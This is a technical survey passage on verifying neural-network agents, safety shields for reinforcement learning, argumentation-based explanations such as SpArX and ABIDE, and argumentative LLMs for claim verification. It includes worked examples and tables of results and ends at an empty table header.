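Each proof so far concerns a single output. When a network controls a machine, each action the network takes changes its next input, so proofs about individual decisions don't show what will happen over a whole run. In the cart-pole example, a series of sensible pushes could still carry the cart into a state that nobody has checked.

An engineer could try to chain the proofs together by using the range of possible states after one step as the input to the next. The trouble is that each range is usually too wide, and the errors build up. Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and a small network steers it halfway back at every step:

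next x = x − ½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x).

If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, it is within 0.5 metres after one step and 0.25 after two. Interval propagation ignores the connection between the car's position and the correction, so it must allow for a car 1 metre to the right that steers another half a metre to the right. Its limit grows to 1.5 metres after one step and 2.25 after two, even though the car is getting closer to the centre.

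### From single agents to teams with memory

Lomuscio's lab began work on this problem in 2018. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues connected a feed-forward network, which has no memory of earlier inputs, to an environment that responds to its actions. They studied whether the combined system could reach an unwanted state in one step, in a fixed number of steps, or at all.

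Real environments are less predictable than this. For example, a gust of wind may or may not follow a given action. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, therefore lets the environment respond to the same action in more than one way. Meanwhile, the lab had extended the method to recurrent networks by copying the network once for each time step, but the resulting feed-forward network soon becomes too big to check. In 2023, *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, by Hosseini and Lomuscio, encoded the recurrent network directly as an integer program and added a method for some specifications with no time limit.

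Most of this work drops the operators for knowledge and strategy that distinguish MCMAS from ordinary model checkers. One model from 2020 keeps strategy, so its specifications can describe what a group of agents can bring about within a limited number of steps. Its agents use neural networks to interpret what they perceive and hand-written rules to choose their actions. None of these models has an operator for knowledge. If a neural network replaced the submarine's mission controller, researchers could use them to check whether the mission ends properly, but not to express what the controller knows about a fault.

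### Environment, observations, memory and policy

The most general version comes from Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. It allows several agents with memory in an unpredictable environment, and has four parts:

- **Environment.** Its state is a list of real numbers, such as a spacecraft's position and angle. A rule takes the current state and all the agents' actions, and gives the set of possible next states.
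- **Observations.** Each agent receives numbers calculated from the state, which may leave out part of it.
- **Memory.** Each agent carries its own list of numbers from one step to the next.
- **Policy.** A network takes the agent's observation and memory, and produces an action and a new memory.

Linear constraints and integer variables have to describe all four parts. ReLU networks meet this condition exactly, but the laws of motion for a swinging pole involve sines and cosines, so Hosseini and colleagues replace the curves with short straight pieces.

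The specifications use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes individual runs of a system. A system meets a specification if every possible run does. The simplest statements are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "height ≤ 2", and the operators include "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Operators can be nested, so "eventually always at the target" means that an agent gets there and stays, while "always eventually at the target" means that it keeps coming back.

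An algorithm can always determine whether a system meets a specification that covers a fixed number of steps. The verifier copies the constraints for each step and links the copies so that each step starts from the state the previous one produced. The size of the resulting integer program grows linearly with the number of steps, but the time needed to solve it may grow exponentially.

No algorithm can always determine whether a recurrent network meets a specification that has no time limit. A recurrent network that calculates with exact real numbers can imitate any computer program. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a network eventually produces a certain output could therefore also determine whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

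Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in the journal version of their paper on unpredictable environments, gave a similar proof for agents without memory. Hosseini and colleagues point out a mistake in it. The proof uses ReLUs to build a function with a jump, but any finite combination of ReLUs is continuous.

### Three steps by hand

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate their methods with a tiny recurrent network. At each step it receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which can be anything between 0 and 1. It calculates

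y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z).

Here z is both the output and the memory, and it starts at 0. The specification is that z is at most 2 after three steps.

The fastest method, bound propagation through time, carries the limits on the environment and the memory from each step to the next. In the example, y₁ is between 0 and 1, and y₂ is between 0 and 2. These ranges alone allow y₁ − y₂ to be as high as 1, so z could rise by 1 at every step. The limit on z is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. This would prove the specification for two steps, but not for three.

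The verifier then uses the exact method, recursive MILP, which links together one copy of the constraints for each step. Three units over three steps need nine on/off switches, which have up to 512 patterns. Before solving the program, the verifier uses the bounds to remove any switches it can. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, the unit that produces y₂ is always on, which leaves six switches and at most 64 patterns.

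This example is small enough to solve by hand. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁. Otherwise y₁ is 0, and the difference is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither can be positive, so z never exceeds 0, and the specification is true.

### Specifications with no time limit

The same calculation proves that z stays at 0 forever, because it starts at 0 and whenever it is 0 before a step, it is 0 afterwards. The states with z = 0 form an inductive invariant, meaning a set that contains every starting state and that the system can't leave. If a specification holds everywhere in such a set, it always holds.

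Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. The first builds up the set of reachable states, as MCMAS does, although with real numbers the set may never stop growing. The second starts with every conceivable state and works out where the system could be after one step, two steps and so on. If the specification holds in all the states that remain, and also holds during the first few steps from the actual starting states, it always holds.

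To disprove "eventually z is at least 1", the verifier can look for a run that loops. If both inputs are 0 at every step, the example is back in its starting state after one step, so it can repeat that step for ever without z reaching 1. Such a run is called a lasso because it may take a few steps to reach the loop. The search needs the exact method, since loose bounds might contain a loop that no real run follows.

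| Specification | How to prove it | How to disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Always p | find an invariant in which p is true | find a run that breaks p within k steps |
| Eventually p | show that every run reaches p within k steps | find a loop that avoids p, or an invariant in which p is false |

Each search has a maximum number of steps, after which the answer is "unknown".

### Experiments in four simulated environments

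Hosseini and colleagues tested recurrent networks on three tasks from Gymnasium, a standard library of simulated environments, and one from PettingZoo, a similar library for environments with several agents. Each question had a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

The first task was to balance a pole on a cart, which started in the centre with the pole upright. The specification required the cart to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole to stay within a given angle, with four angles tested from 4.5° to 18°. A network with two recurrent layers of 16 units passed for all four angles, in at most 12 seconds each, which means that in the model it keeps the pole up indefinitely. A network with a single layer of 16 units failed every time, and the verifier found each failure in less than three seconds. A network with a single layer of 32 units was much harder to check, with one check taking over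 two hours and two others reaching the time limit.

The second task was to eventually swing a pendulum upright, and the searches covered up to 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the questions. Each question took between half a minute and three minutes for a network with 10 units, and between 36 minutes and two hours for one with 20. For a network with two layers of 10 units, three of the four questions reached the limit.

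The third task, landing a spacecraft in wind, allows a comparison with the lab's earlier methods. The network had two layers of 32 units, and the question was whether the craft's angle would be less than 9° after a given number of steps. The table gives times in seconds:

| Steps | Copying the network (2019) | Direct encoding (2023) | With bounds and fewer switches (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 7 | under 0.1 |
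| 3 | 437 | 27 | 14 |
| 5 | 7,972 | 80 | 50 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 394 | 287 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 2,241 | 553 |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the latest speedup as about an order of magnitude at longer horizons. But at ten steps, which cover just the beginning of a landing, the new method is only about four times as fast as the 2023 method.

In the last task, two or four agents had to spread out over the same number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent had a network with two layers of eight units. The specifications, checked over at most nine steps, were that the first agent would reach a landmark and stay there, or that it would keep returning to one. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

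The largest of these networks has 64 recurrent units, far fewer than the tens of thousands that VeriNet could handle for a single output.

### Shielding

The agents in these experiments learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its network to earn more reward. A verifier checks the agent after it has learned, whereas a shield restricts its actions while it runs, and often while it learns too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes shields that either remove unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. In both cases the guarantee comes from the shield, so it doesn't depend on how large or hard to understand the agent's network is.

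Francesco Belardinelli, who leads Imperial's Formal Methods in AI group, has developed several kinds of shield with his colleagues. The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the agent a budget of risk. It first calculates, for every state, an upper limit on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Whenever the agent acts, it has to assign a new budget to each state that might come next. The average of the new budgets, weighted by probability, can't exceed the old budget, and no state's budget can be lower than the limit calculated for it.

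Suppose a robot has a risk budget of 5 per cent, and an action leads to a corridor with probability 0.9 and to the top of some stairs with probability 0.1. If the minimum risks are 1 per cent in the corridor and 30 per cent at the stairs, the action needs a budget of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 per cent, so the robot may take it. If the minimum risk at the stairs were 50 per cent instead, the action would need 5.9 per cent, and the shield would stop the robot from choosing it outright. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent that follows these rules never exceeds its original budget, even during training.

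### Changing an agent without making it unsafe

A shield doesn't make the agent safer. If the agent retrains for a new task and forgets how to avoid an old danger, the shield may hide the problem by correcting each unsafe action.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, limit how the agent's network can change. Matthew Wicker, also at Imperial, works on proofs that cover a whole range of weights at once. The bound propagation in earlier sections keeps the weights fixed and lets the input vary. SafeAdapt fixes the input and lets the weights vary:

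1. **List the dangers.** An engineer supplies a rule for which actions could lead straight to an unsafe state, such as "next to a hole, don't step towards it". The program lists every state with at least one unsafe action.
2. **Find a safe region.** The program looks for the largest range around each current weight such that, for any combination of weights within those ranges, interval bounds prove that the agent chooses a safe action in every listed state.
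3. **Retrain inside it.** The agent learns the new task in the usual way, but after each update the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge.

In step 2, the program checks the total probability that the network gives to safe actions. If a state has three safe actions and their total is above ¾, at least one of them has a probability above ¼. Any unsafe action then has less than ¼, so the agent's first choice is safe. The test is sound, but it is incomplete because an agent with a lower total may still be safe.

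Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The agent learned one layout and then retrained on another. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them:

| Retraining | Safe choices beside the old holes | Safe runs on the old layout | Success on the new layout |
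|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On larger grids, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old layout, but did slightly worse on the new layout on the eight-by-eight grid. The guarantee covers only the old holes, so the agent could still fall into a new one. The safe region also may not contain any network that is good at the new task. And the method has to list every dangerous state, so it only works in environments with a finite number of them.

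### When the model of the environment is wrong

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the environment. If a real pole falls faster than the model allows, Hosseini and colleagues' proof may not apply to it. If the robot slips on the stairs twice as often as the shield assumes, its true risk may be well over 5 per cent. SafeAdapt needs less information because it doesn't use the exact probabilities, but a danger missing from its list would also undermine its guarantee.

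One response is to make the model more cautious. Hosseini and colleagues allow an environment to have several possible next states, so an engineer can include a margin for error in the physics, though a wide margin makes a true specification harder to prove. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to probabilities, and identifies Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield as the closest earlier work. If a robot has slipped 10 times in 100 attempts, its true chance of slipping could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent. The new shield allows only behaviour that would be safe for every value in such a range. As the agent gathers data, the range narrows and the shield becomes less restrictive. The safety guarantee holds with high confidence throughout learning.

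Belardinelli's group has also tried replacing the hand-written model behind a shield with a learned one. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), the agent learns the model from what it observes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli use a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The shield allows an action only if a simple backup controller could very probably return the system to a safe region afterwards. However, someone has to supply the backup controller and a region in which it is certain to keep the system safe, which takes some knowledge of how the system behaves.

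The group's newest shield shows how much the guarantee weakens as that knowledge disappears. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train one policy to earn reward and another to stay safe, and the second takes over when the first proposes something too risky. The shield can also enforce rules that depend on the past, such as "after picking up a diver, return to the surface within 30 steps". It has three modes:

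| What the shield has | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|
| The true transition probabilities | from the start of training |
| Probabilities estimated from experience | with high probability, after enough visits to every combination of state and action |
| No model, only a direct estimate of risk | once the estimates have converged |

The second condition is demanding. In an environment with 100 states, if the shield looks 10 steps ahead and tolerates an error of 1 percentage point, the formula gives about 100 million visits to each combination, not counting a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. The combinations include dangerous actions, so the agent would have to try those many times before the guarantee applied.

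In practice the shield did much better than this worst case. On small navigation and control tasks, it reached the intended level of safety almost every time, with most of the exceptions in the larger environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also combined it with DreamerV3, a system that learns a neural model of its environment, to play the Atari submarine game Seaquest from the screen. The combined system scored higher than the other methods they tried and rarely broke the safety rules. For a game of this size, though, the guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate enough, which they assume but do not prove.

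## Argument graphs and how they explain a neural network

A proof or a shield can guarantee that a network avoids certain actions without explaining why it chose a particular one. Toni's group works on explaining such choices, mainly using graphs in which arguments attack or support one another.

### Arguments that can stand together

The simplest argument graphs come from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, who wanted to find the basic mechanism that people use when they argue and implement it on computers. His framework leaves out the content of the arguments and records only which ones attack which. Suppose a bank is considering a mortgage application, and there are three arguments:

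- A: The bank should refuse, because the applicant's income is too low.
- B: The income figure is out of date, because she has started a better-paid job.
- C: The new job doesn't count, because it ends next month.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks one of its members. A alone isn't admissible, because it doesn't attack B. A and C together are admissible, because C attacks B and nothing attacks C. This is the largest admissible set, so the bank refuses.

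Now suppose the applicant has a letter saying that the job is permanent, so that B and C attack each other. Both {A, C} and {B} are then admissible, and no argument can be added to either set without making it inadmissible. A cautious rule accepts only arguments that nothing attacks, together with those they defend, so here it accepts none. A bolder rule allows the bank to adopt either set.

Assumption-based argumentation, which Toni helped to develop, adds a way of building the arguments. It starts from rules and assumptions, and each assumption has a contrary, a statement that would defeat it. For example, a rule might be that the applicant earns enough if her payslip shows £40,000 and the payslip is genuine. "The payslip is genuine" is an assumption, and its contrary is "the payslip is forged". Any argument that concludes the payslip is forged then attacks every argument that relies on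 that assumption. A program can work out these attacks from the rules, so nobody has to list them. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that assumptions can have degrees of strength.

### Arguments with scores

Degrees of strength are useful when the evidence is mixed. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) consists of a set of arguments, a list of attacks, a list of supports, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's strength before considering its attackers and supporters. A gradual semantics is a rule that calculates each argument's final strength from these components.

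Toni's group often uses a rule called DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago, Toni and others introduced in 2016. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) gives the formulas. The rule first combines the strengths of all the attackers into one number, and those of all the supporters into another:

combined strength of x₁, …, xₖ = 1 − (1 − x₁) × … × (1 − xₖ).

If there are no attackers or no supporters, that number is 0. If v⁺ is the combined support and v⁻ the combined attack, then

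final strength = base + (1 − base) × (v⁺ − v⁻) if v⁺ is at least v⁻

final strength = base − base × (v⁻ − v⁺) if v⁻ is larger.

Surplus support moves the score part of the way towards 1, and surplus attack moves it part of the way towards 0. For example, if a claim has a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.85 and an attacker at 0.70, the surplus support is 0.15 and the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. A second attacker at 0.4 would raise the combined attack to 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82 and reduce the final strength to 0.515.

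In a graph without loops, a program calculates each argument's strength once, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and working towards the main claim. If the graph has loops, the program has to keep recalculating the strengths, and they may never stop changing.

There are several other rules. The table gives the final strength of a claim with a base score of 0.5 in four situations:

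| Rule | Supporter 0.85, attacker 0.70 | Attacker 0.70 only | Attacker 0.70, supporter 0 | Two supporters and one attacker, all at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAD | 0.538 | 0.150 | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.575 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.511 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.750 |
| Network-based | 0.537 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.731 |

According to the formula in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, calculates one score from a claim's attackers and another from its supporters, and averages the two if the claim has both. As a result, adding a worthless supporter more than doubles the claim's strength, from 0.150 to 0.325. DF-QuAD removes this jump ("DF" stands for "discontinuity-free").

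DF-QuAD has its own flaw in that if an argument has an attacker and a supporter both at full strength, its other attackers and supporters make no difference, as Potyka (2020) points out in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*. The quadratic energy rule avoids this by adding up the strengths. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) gives a version in which E is the total support minus the total attack. The score moves E²/(1 + E²) of the way towards 1 if E is positive, or towards 0 if E is negative.

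If the bank approved everyone with a score above 0.55, the applicant in the first column would be approved under DF-QuAD and rejected under the other three rules. A final strength is therefore not a probability, and a threshold chosen for one rule may not suit another.

### Reading a network as a graph

The network-based rule in the table is Potyka's. He noticed that a feed-forward network does much the same calculation as a gradual semantics. Each unit can be read as an argument, and each weight between two units as a support if it is positive or an attack if it is negative. The size of the weight determines how much the support or attack counts. The constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum gives the argument's base score.

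Potyka worked with units that use the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For these units,

final strength = logistic(constant + sum of weight × strength over all attackers and supporters),

and the base score is logistic(constant). If the constant is 0, the base score is 0.5. With a supporter at 0.85, an attacker at 0.70, and weights of 1 and −1, the sum is 0.15 and the final strength is 0.537. This is exactly what the unit would output, so the graph is the same network in a different notation.

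He also checked the rule against 14 properties that argumentation researchers consider desirable. For example, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength should cancel out, and adding an attacker should never make an argument stronger. The network-based rule satisfies all 14 except when a base score is exactly 0 or 1, because such a score can never change. DF-QuAD satisfies fewer of the properties, even though it was designed for argumentation.

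Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, object that a base score is supposed to be a prior judgement, while a network's parameters start out random. Training replaces the random values with ones that fit the data, so the constant is still hard to describe as a prior judgement.

*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of unit, including ReLUs. Its definition for ReLUs can give the wrong strength when the constant is negative, because it sets the base score to ReLU(constant), which is then 0. For example, the mortgage unit that computes 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1 outputs 4 for an income of 4 and a debt of 1, but the corresponding argument would have a strength of 5. Storing the constant itself would fix this. The error doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which compare networks with each other.

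A bigger problem is that the graph is as large as the network. Potyka concedes that networks "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density" even when read as arguments. Two layers of 50 units have 2,500 attacks and supports between them.

### SpArX

SpArX shrinks the network before turning it into a graph:

1. Run the network on a set of examples, such as its training data, and record what every hidden unit outputs.
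2. Within each layer, group the units whose outputs are most alike. The user chooses how many groups to keep.
3. Replace each group with a single unit. Its constant and incoming weights are the averages for the group, and its outgoing weights are the totals.
4. Read the smaller network as a graph of arguments.

The merged unit's outgoing weights are totals because it replaces the whole group. Suppose two units output 1.7 and 1.8, and their weights into the next unit are 1 and 2. Together they contribute 1.7 + 3.6 = 5.3. A merged unit with an output of 1.75 and a weight of 3 contributes 5.25, which is almost the same.

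Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that answers 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two of its four hidden units respond only when the second input is 1 and the first is 0, and the other two respond only when the first is 1 and the second is 0. SpArX merges each pair into one argument. The resulting arguments, "second but not first" and "first but not second", both support the output and together correctly describe the rule the network learned.

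This kind of graph covers all inputs. To explain a single decision, SpArX creates random variations of that input and recalculates the weights so that the merged network is most accurate near it.

### Measuring faithfulness

Ayoobi and colleagues measure unfaithfulness in two ways. Output error adds up the squared differences between the original network's outputs and those of its replacement. Structural error does the same for every unit, comparing each hidden unit with the merged unit that replaces it. For whole networks, they compare SpArX with HAP, which compresses a network by deleting its least sensitive parameters. For single decisions, they compare it with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour near one input.

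The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, and the table gives the errors when SpArX and HAP compressed them by 80 per cent. The iris data describe flowers, and COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, for whom the network predicts reoffending within two years. Lower is better:

| Measure | Method | Iris | Breast cancer | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output error, all inputs | HAP | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
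| | SpArX | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Structural error, all inputs | HAP | 3.00 | 116.20 | 1.20 |
| | SpArX | 0.02 | 2.34 | 0.05 |
| Output error near one input | LIME | 0.321 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| | SpArX | 0.071 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

SpArX also did well on larger networks, with up to five hidden layers of 500 units, that classify forests. Its output error near one input never exceeded 0.0064, while LIME's was between 0.24 and 0.37.

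Neither comparison is quite fair. Engineers normally retrain a network after compressing it, but Ayoobi and colleagues didn't, because they wanted to explain the original network. They say the results don't show that SpArX is a better compression method. LIME's formula is far smaller than a merged network, so we should expect it to fit less well.

The most faithful graphs may be unreadable. Ayoobi and colleagues measure an explanation's "cognitive complexity" by multiplying together the number of merged units in each hidden layer. For two layers of 50 units each, 80 per cent compression reduces this from 2,500 to 100. At the same compression, five layers of 500 units each still have a complexity of ten billion, because each layer keeps 100 merged units.

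### What a merged unit means

The graph that Ayoobi and colleagues present as readable comes from a much smaller COMPAS network, with one hidden layer of 20 units. SpArX merged these units into three, and the picture leaves out the weakest connections. The merged network apparently gave the same answer as the original for 94.6 per cent of people, compared with 98.3 per cent when SpArX compressed the original by only 20 per cent.

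One of the three merged units attacks the conclusion that the person will reoffend, and the other two support it. One of these two has only one visible supporter, a data column called "is_violent_recid". Ayoobi and colleagues note that everyone in the data with a "yes" in this column did reoffend, and treat this as confirming their reading of the graph. But the column seems to record reoffending itself, so the network may be using the answer as an input. If so, the graph has revealed a serious flaw in the model, which is a good reason to draw such graphs.

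That unit was easy to interpret because it had one visible input. Most merged units have several and no name. The SpArX team labels each one with a word cloud of the features that influence it most, with supporting features in green and attacking features in red. This works reasonably well for one hidden layer. In a second layer, each label becomes a cloud made up of other word clouds, and a list of features may not match a concept that a person would recognise.

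The SpArX team left human studies to future work, so it is unknown whether people find these graphs useful. Albini and colleagues tested their own argumentative explanations on people, who understood the explanations and found that they matched their judgement. However, the SpArX team says it is hard to establish how faithful those earlier explanations are, because they rely on approximations of the network.

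### What merging loses

Merging also loses information about which attacks and supports matter. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, a study by researchers at Imperial and Cardiff, scored every argument by how much the output changes when its base score changes slightly. They scored every attack and support by its average effect when added to different combinations of the others. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring items were still in the top ten after merging:

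| Data | Arguments, 20% compression | Arguments, 80% | Attacks and supports, 20% | Attacks and supports, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 58% | 73% | 28% | 39% |
| Diabetes | 82% | 59% | 25% | 49% |
| Breast cancer | 78% | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| COMPAS | 88% | 60% | 31% | 62% |

Peacock and colleagues conclude that merging preserves the importance of arguments well but preserves the importance of individual attacks and supports poorly. The two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable, because scoring attacks and supports takes so long that the team used networks with at most ten units per layer for that half. Even so, the poor result for attacks and supports is a serious problem for a method that explains a network by showing which arguments attack or support others.

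This also affects contestability, because someone who successfully disputes a connection in the merged graph can't yet count on the same correction working in the original network. Peacock and colleagues calculated how the merged network's weights would have to change to produce a desired output, then spread those changes evenly over the original network's weights. This produced the desired output in only 2 to 21 per cent of cases, though it usually brought the output closer. They suspect that spreading the changes evenly was the mistake.

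Errors can also build up in deep networks, because SpArX groups the units in every layer according to the original network's outputs, ignoring errors caused by merging in earlier layers. Kim and Lee instead merge one layer at a time and recalculate the outputs before starting the next. On a breast cancer network with 20 layers of 100 units, this reduced the output error by about a fifth, but the structural error by only 6 per cent.

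Finally, units that behave alike on the examples may behave differently on other inputs. In the earlier example of the town with two low-income postcodes, one unit might detect the postcodes and another might detect low incomes. SpArX would merge them, and the merged network could then be wrong about a well-paid applicant from one of those postcodes.

### ABIDE

Argument graphs are easier to read when each argument is a plain statement from the start, as in argumentative LLMs, where a language model writes the arguments. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to checking a model for bias. Its method, ABIDE, looks at how the model treats people similar to a given person.

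Suppose the bank's network refuses a woman, and the 40 applicants most like her are 20 women, of whom it approves 12, and 20 men, of whom it approves 16. ABIDE builds a graph with four arguments:

| Argument | Base score | Attacks | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women here get approved | 0.6 | women are disadvantaged | women are advantaged |
| Men here get approved | 0.8 | women are advantaged | women are disadvantaged |
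| Women are disadvantaged here | 0 | – | – |
| Women are advantaged here | 0 | – | – |

Under DF-QuAD, the strength of "women are disadvantaged here" is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is simply the difference between the approval rates.

The comparison group may have been badly chosen, so ABIDE checks whether it is large enough, whether it leaves out anyone who falls between two of its members, and whether it has a reasonable mix of men and women. Each failed check adds another attacker. If the user wants at least 50 people, a group of 40 is a fifth too small, which gives an attacker with a strength of 0.2. The combined attack rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the strength of the disadvantage falls to 0.12.

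ABIDE can repeat this with groups of different sizes and combine the results in a final argument, "there is a bias against women", whose strength starts at 0. If the nearest 100 applicants give a disadvantage of 0.1, the final strength is 1 − 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.21. This is higher than either result alone, but the 40 people are also among the 100, so some of the evidence counts twice.

To test the method, Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection [Technical Report]*, built three models with known biases, using US census data on income. They compared ABIDE with IRB, an earlier method based on argumentation, on 1,000 people with groups of 100:

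| Who always gets the bad outcome | ABIDE accuracy | IRB accuracy | ABIDE time | IRB time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 100% | 100% | 3.9 s | 48 s |
| All Black women | 100% | 0% | 0.4 s | 9 s |
| Women in groups where an ordinary model was already biased | 100% | 74% | 5.0 s | 49 s |

IRB failed on the second model because it checks for bias on one feature at a time, not on combinations such as race and sex. The third test favours ABIDE because the team used the same difference in success rates that ABIDE measures to choose which women the model would treat badly.

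They also tried both methods on models without a known bias. In a model trained on the COMPAS data, ABIDE found 77 cases of bias against African Americans and IRB found 2. When GPT-4o made the predictions instead, ABIDE found 129 and IRB found none. Ayoobi and colleagues point out that earlier research also found bias against African Americans in these data. But nobody knows the true number of biased decisions, so ABIDE's higher counts could include false alarms.

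ABIDE's graph faithfully explains how ABIDE reached its verdict. It doesn't explain how the network reached its decisions, because ABIDE uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Someone who disagrees with the verdict can still challenge a specific part of the reasoning, such as the choice of comparison group. Ayoobi and colleagues propose turning the graph into a conversation in which one side alleges bias and the other questions the evidence, but they haven't built this or tested it with users.

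## Argumentative large language models and how a user contests them

An argument graph lets a person object to one step of a decision and see what changes. Toni's group has applied this idea to large language models. In an argumentative LLM (ArgLLM), a language model writes and scores the arguments, and a gradual semantics computes the decision.

### The case for contestable AI

Leofante, Toni and their colleagues cite several laws and guidelines in support of contestability. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions. The OECD's AI principles call for plain information about the factors and logic behind a decision, so that the people it harms can challenge it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, includes contestability among its nine principles for responsible algorithms. The British government's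 white paper on AI regulation treats it as a key principle.

Leofante and colleagues argue that contestability takes four things. The system must explain its decision, the person must have grounds for objecting, the system must be able to correct itself, and the two must be able to exchange explanations and objections. Their example is a lender with three rules:

- An applicant with a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed.
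- Continuously employed applicants get a loan.
- Nobody else does.

Suppose the lender refuses a woman who took parental leave. She could dispute the outcome without knowing the rules. If she knows them, she can make the stronger objection that her leave shouldn't count as a break in employment. A regulator could object to the definition of a break, whoever the applicant is. The lender could then add an exception.

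Common explanation methods give her less information she could use to contest the decision. LIME might show that career breaks counted against her, but not which rule they triggered. A counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, might show that she would have got the loan without the career break. Leofante and colleagues object that such methods ignore the possibility that the decision was wrong.

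They believe computational argumentation can meet all four needs, but admit that a complete system would take a lot of engineering. They also suggest formal verification as a complement and cite the work on Boeing's key-point network as an example.

### From a claim to a verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced ArgLLMs as a way to judge whether claims are true. One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The simplest version has three steps:

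1. One prompt asks the model for a short argument that supports the claim, and another asks for one that attacks it. If the model has no convincing argument for one side, it can answer "N/A".
2. A further prompt asks how confident the model is, from 0 to 100 per cent, that each argument is accurate and makes a compelling case. These figures become the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. If this is above 0.5 the verdict is "true", and otherwise it is "false".

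The language model plays no part in the last step, so the same graph always gives the same verdict.

This is the depth-1 version, with a claim and two arguments. At depth 2, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those arguments, making seven in total, counting the claim. Suppose the claim's supporter starts at 0.85 and has a supporter at 0.6 and an attacker at 0.8. Its strength falls to 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the claim's attacker starts at 0.70 and has a supporter at 0.9 and an attacker at 0.5, its strength rises to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.82. A claim that starts at 0.5 then ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.43, so the verdict is "false", whereas at depth 1 it would have been "true".

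The claim also needs a base score. Freedman and colleagues tried both a neutral 0.5, which makes the verdict depend only on the arguments, and the model's own confidence in the claim.

### Accuracy

The experiments used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. Freedman and colleagues ran seven main models on all three sets, and GPT-4o only on MedClaim. All of these models are now well out of date.

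They compared ArgLLMs with asking the model directly, asking for its confidence in the claim, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of correct verdicts, with ArgLLMs at depth 1:

| Claims | Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Confidence alone | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, starting from confidence |
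|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
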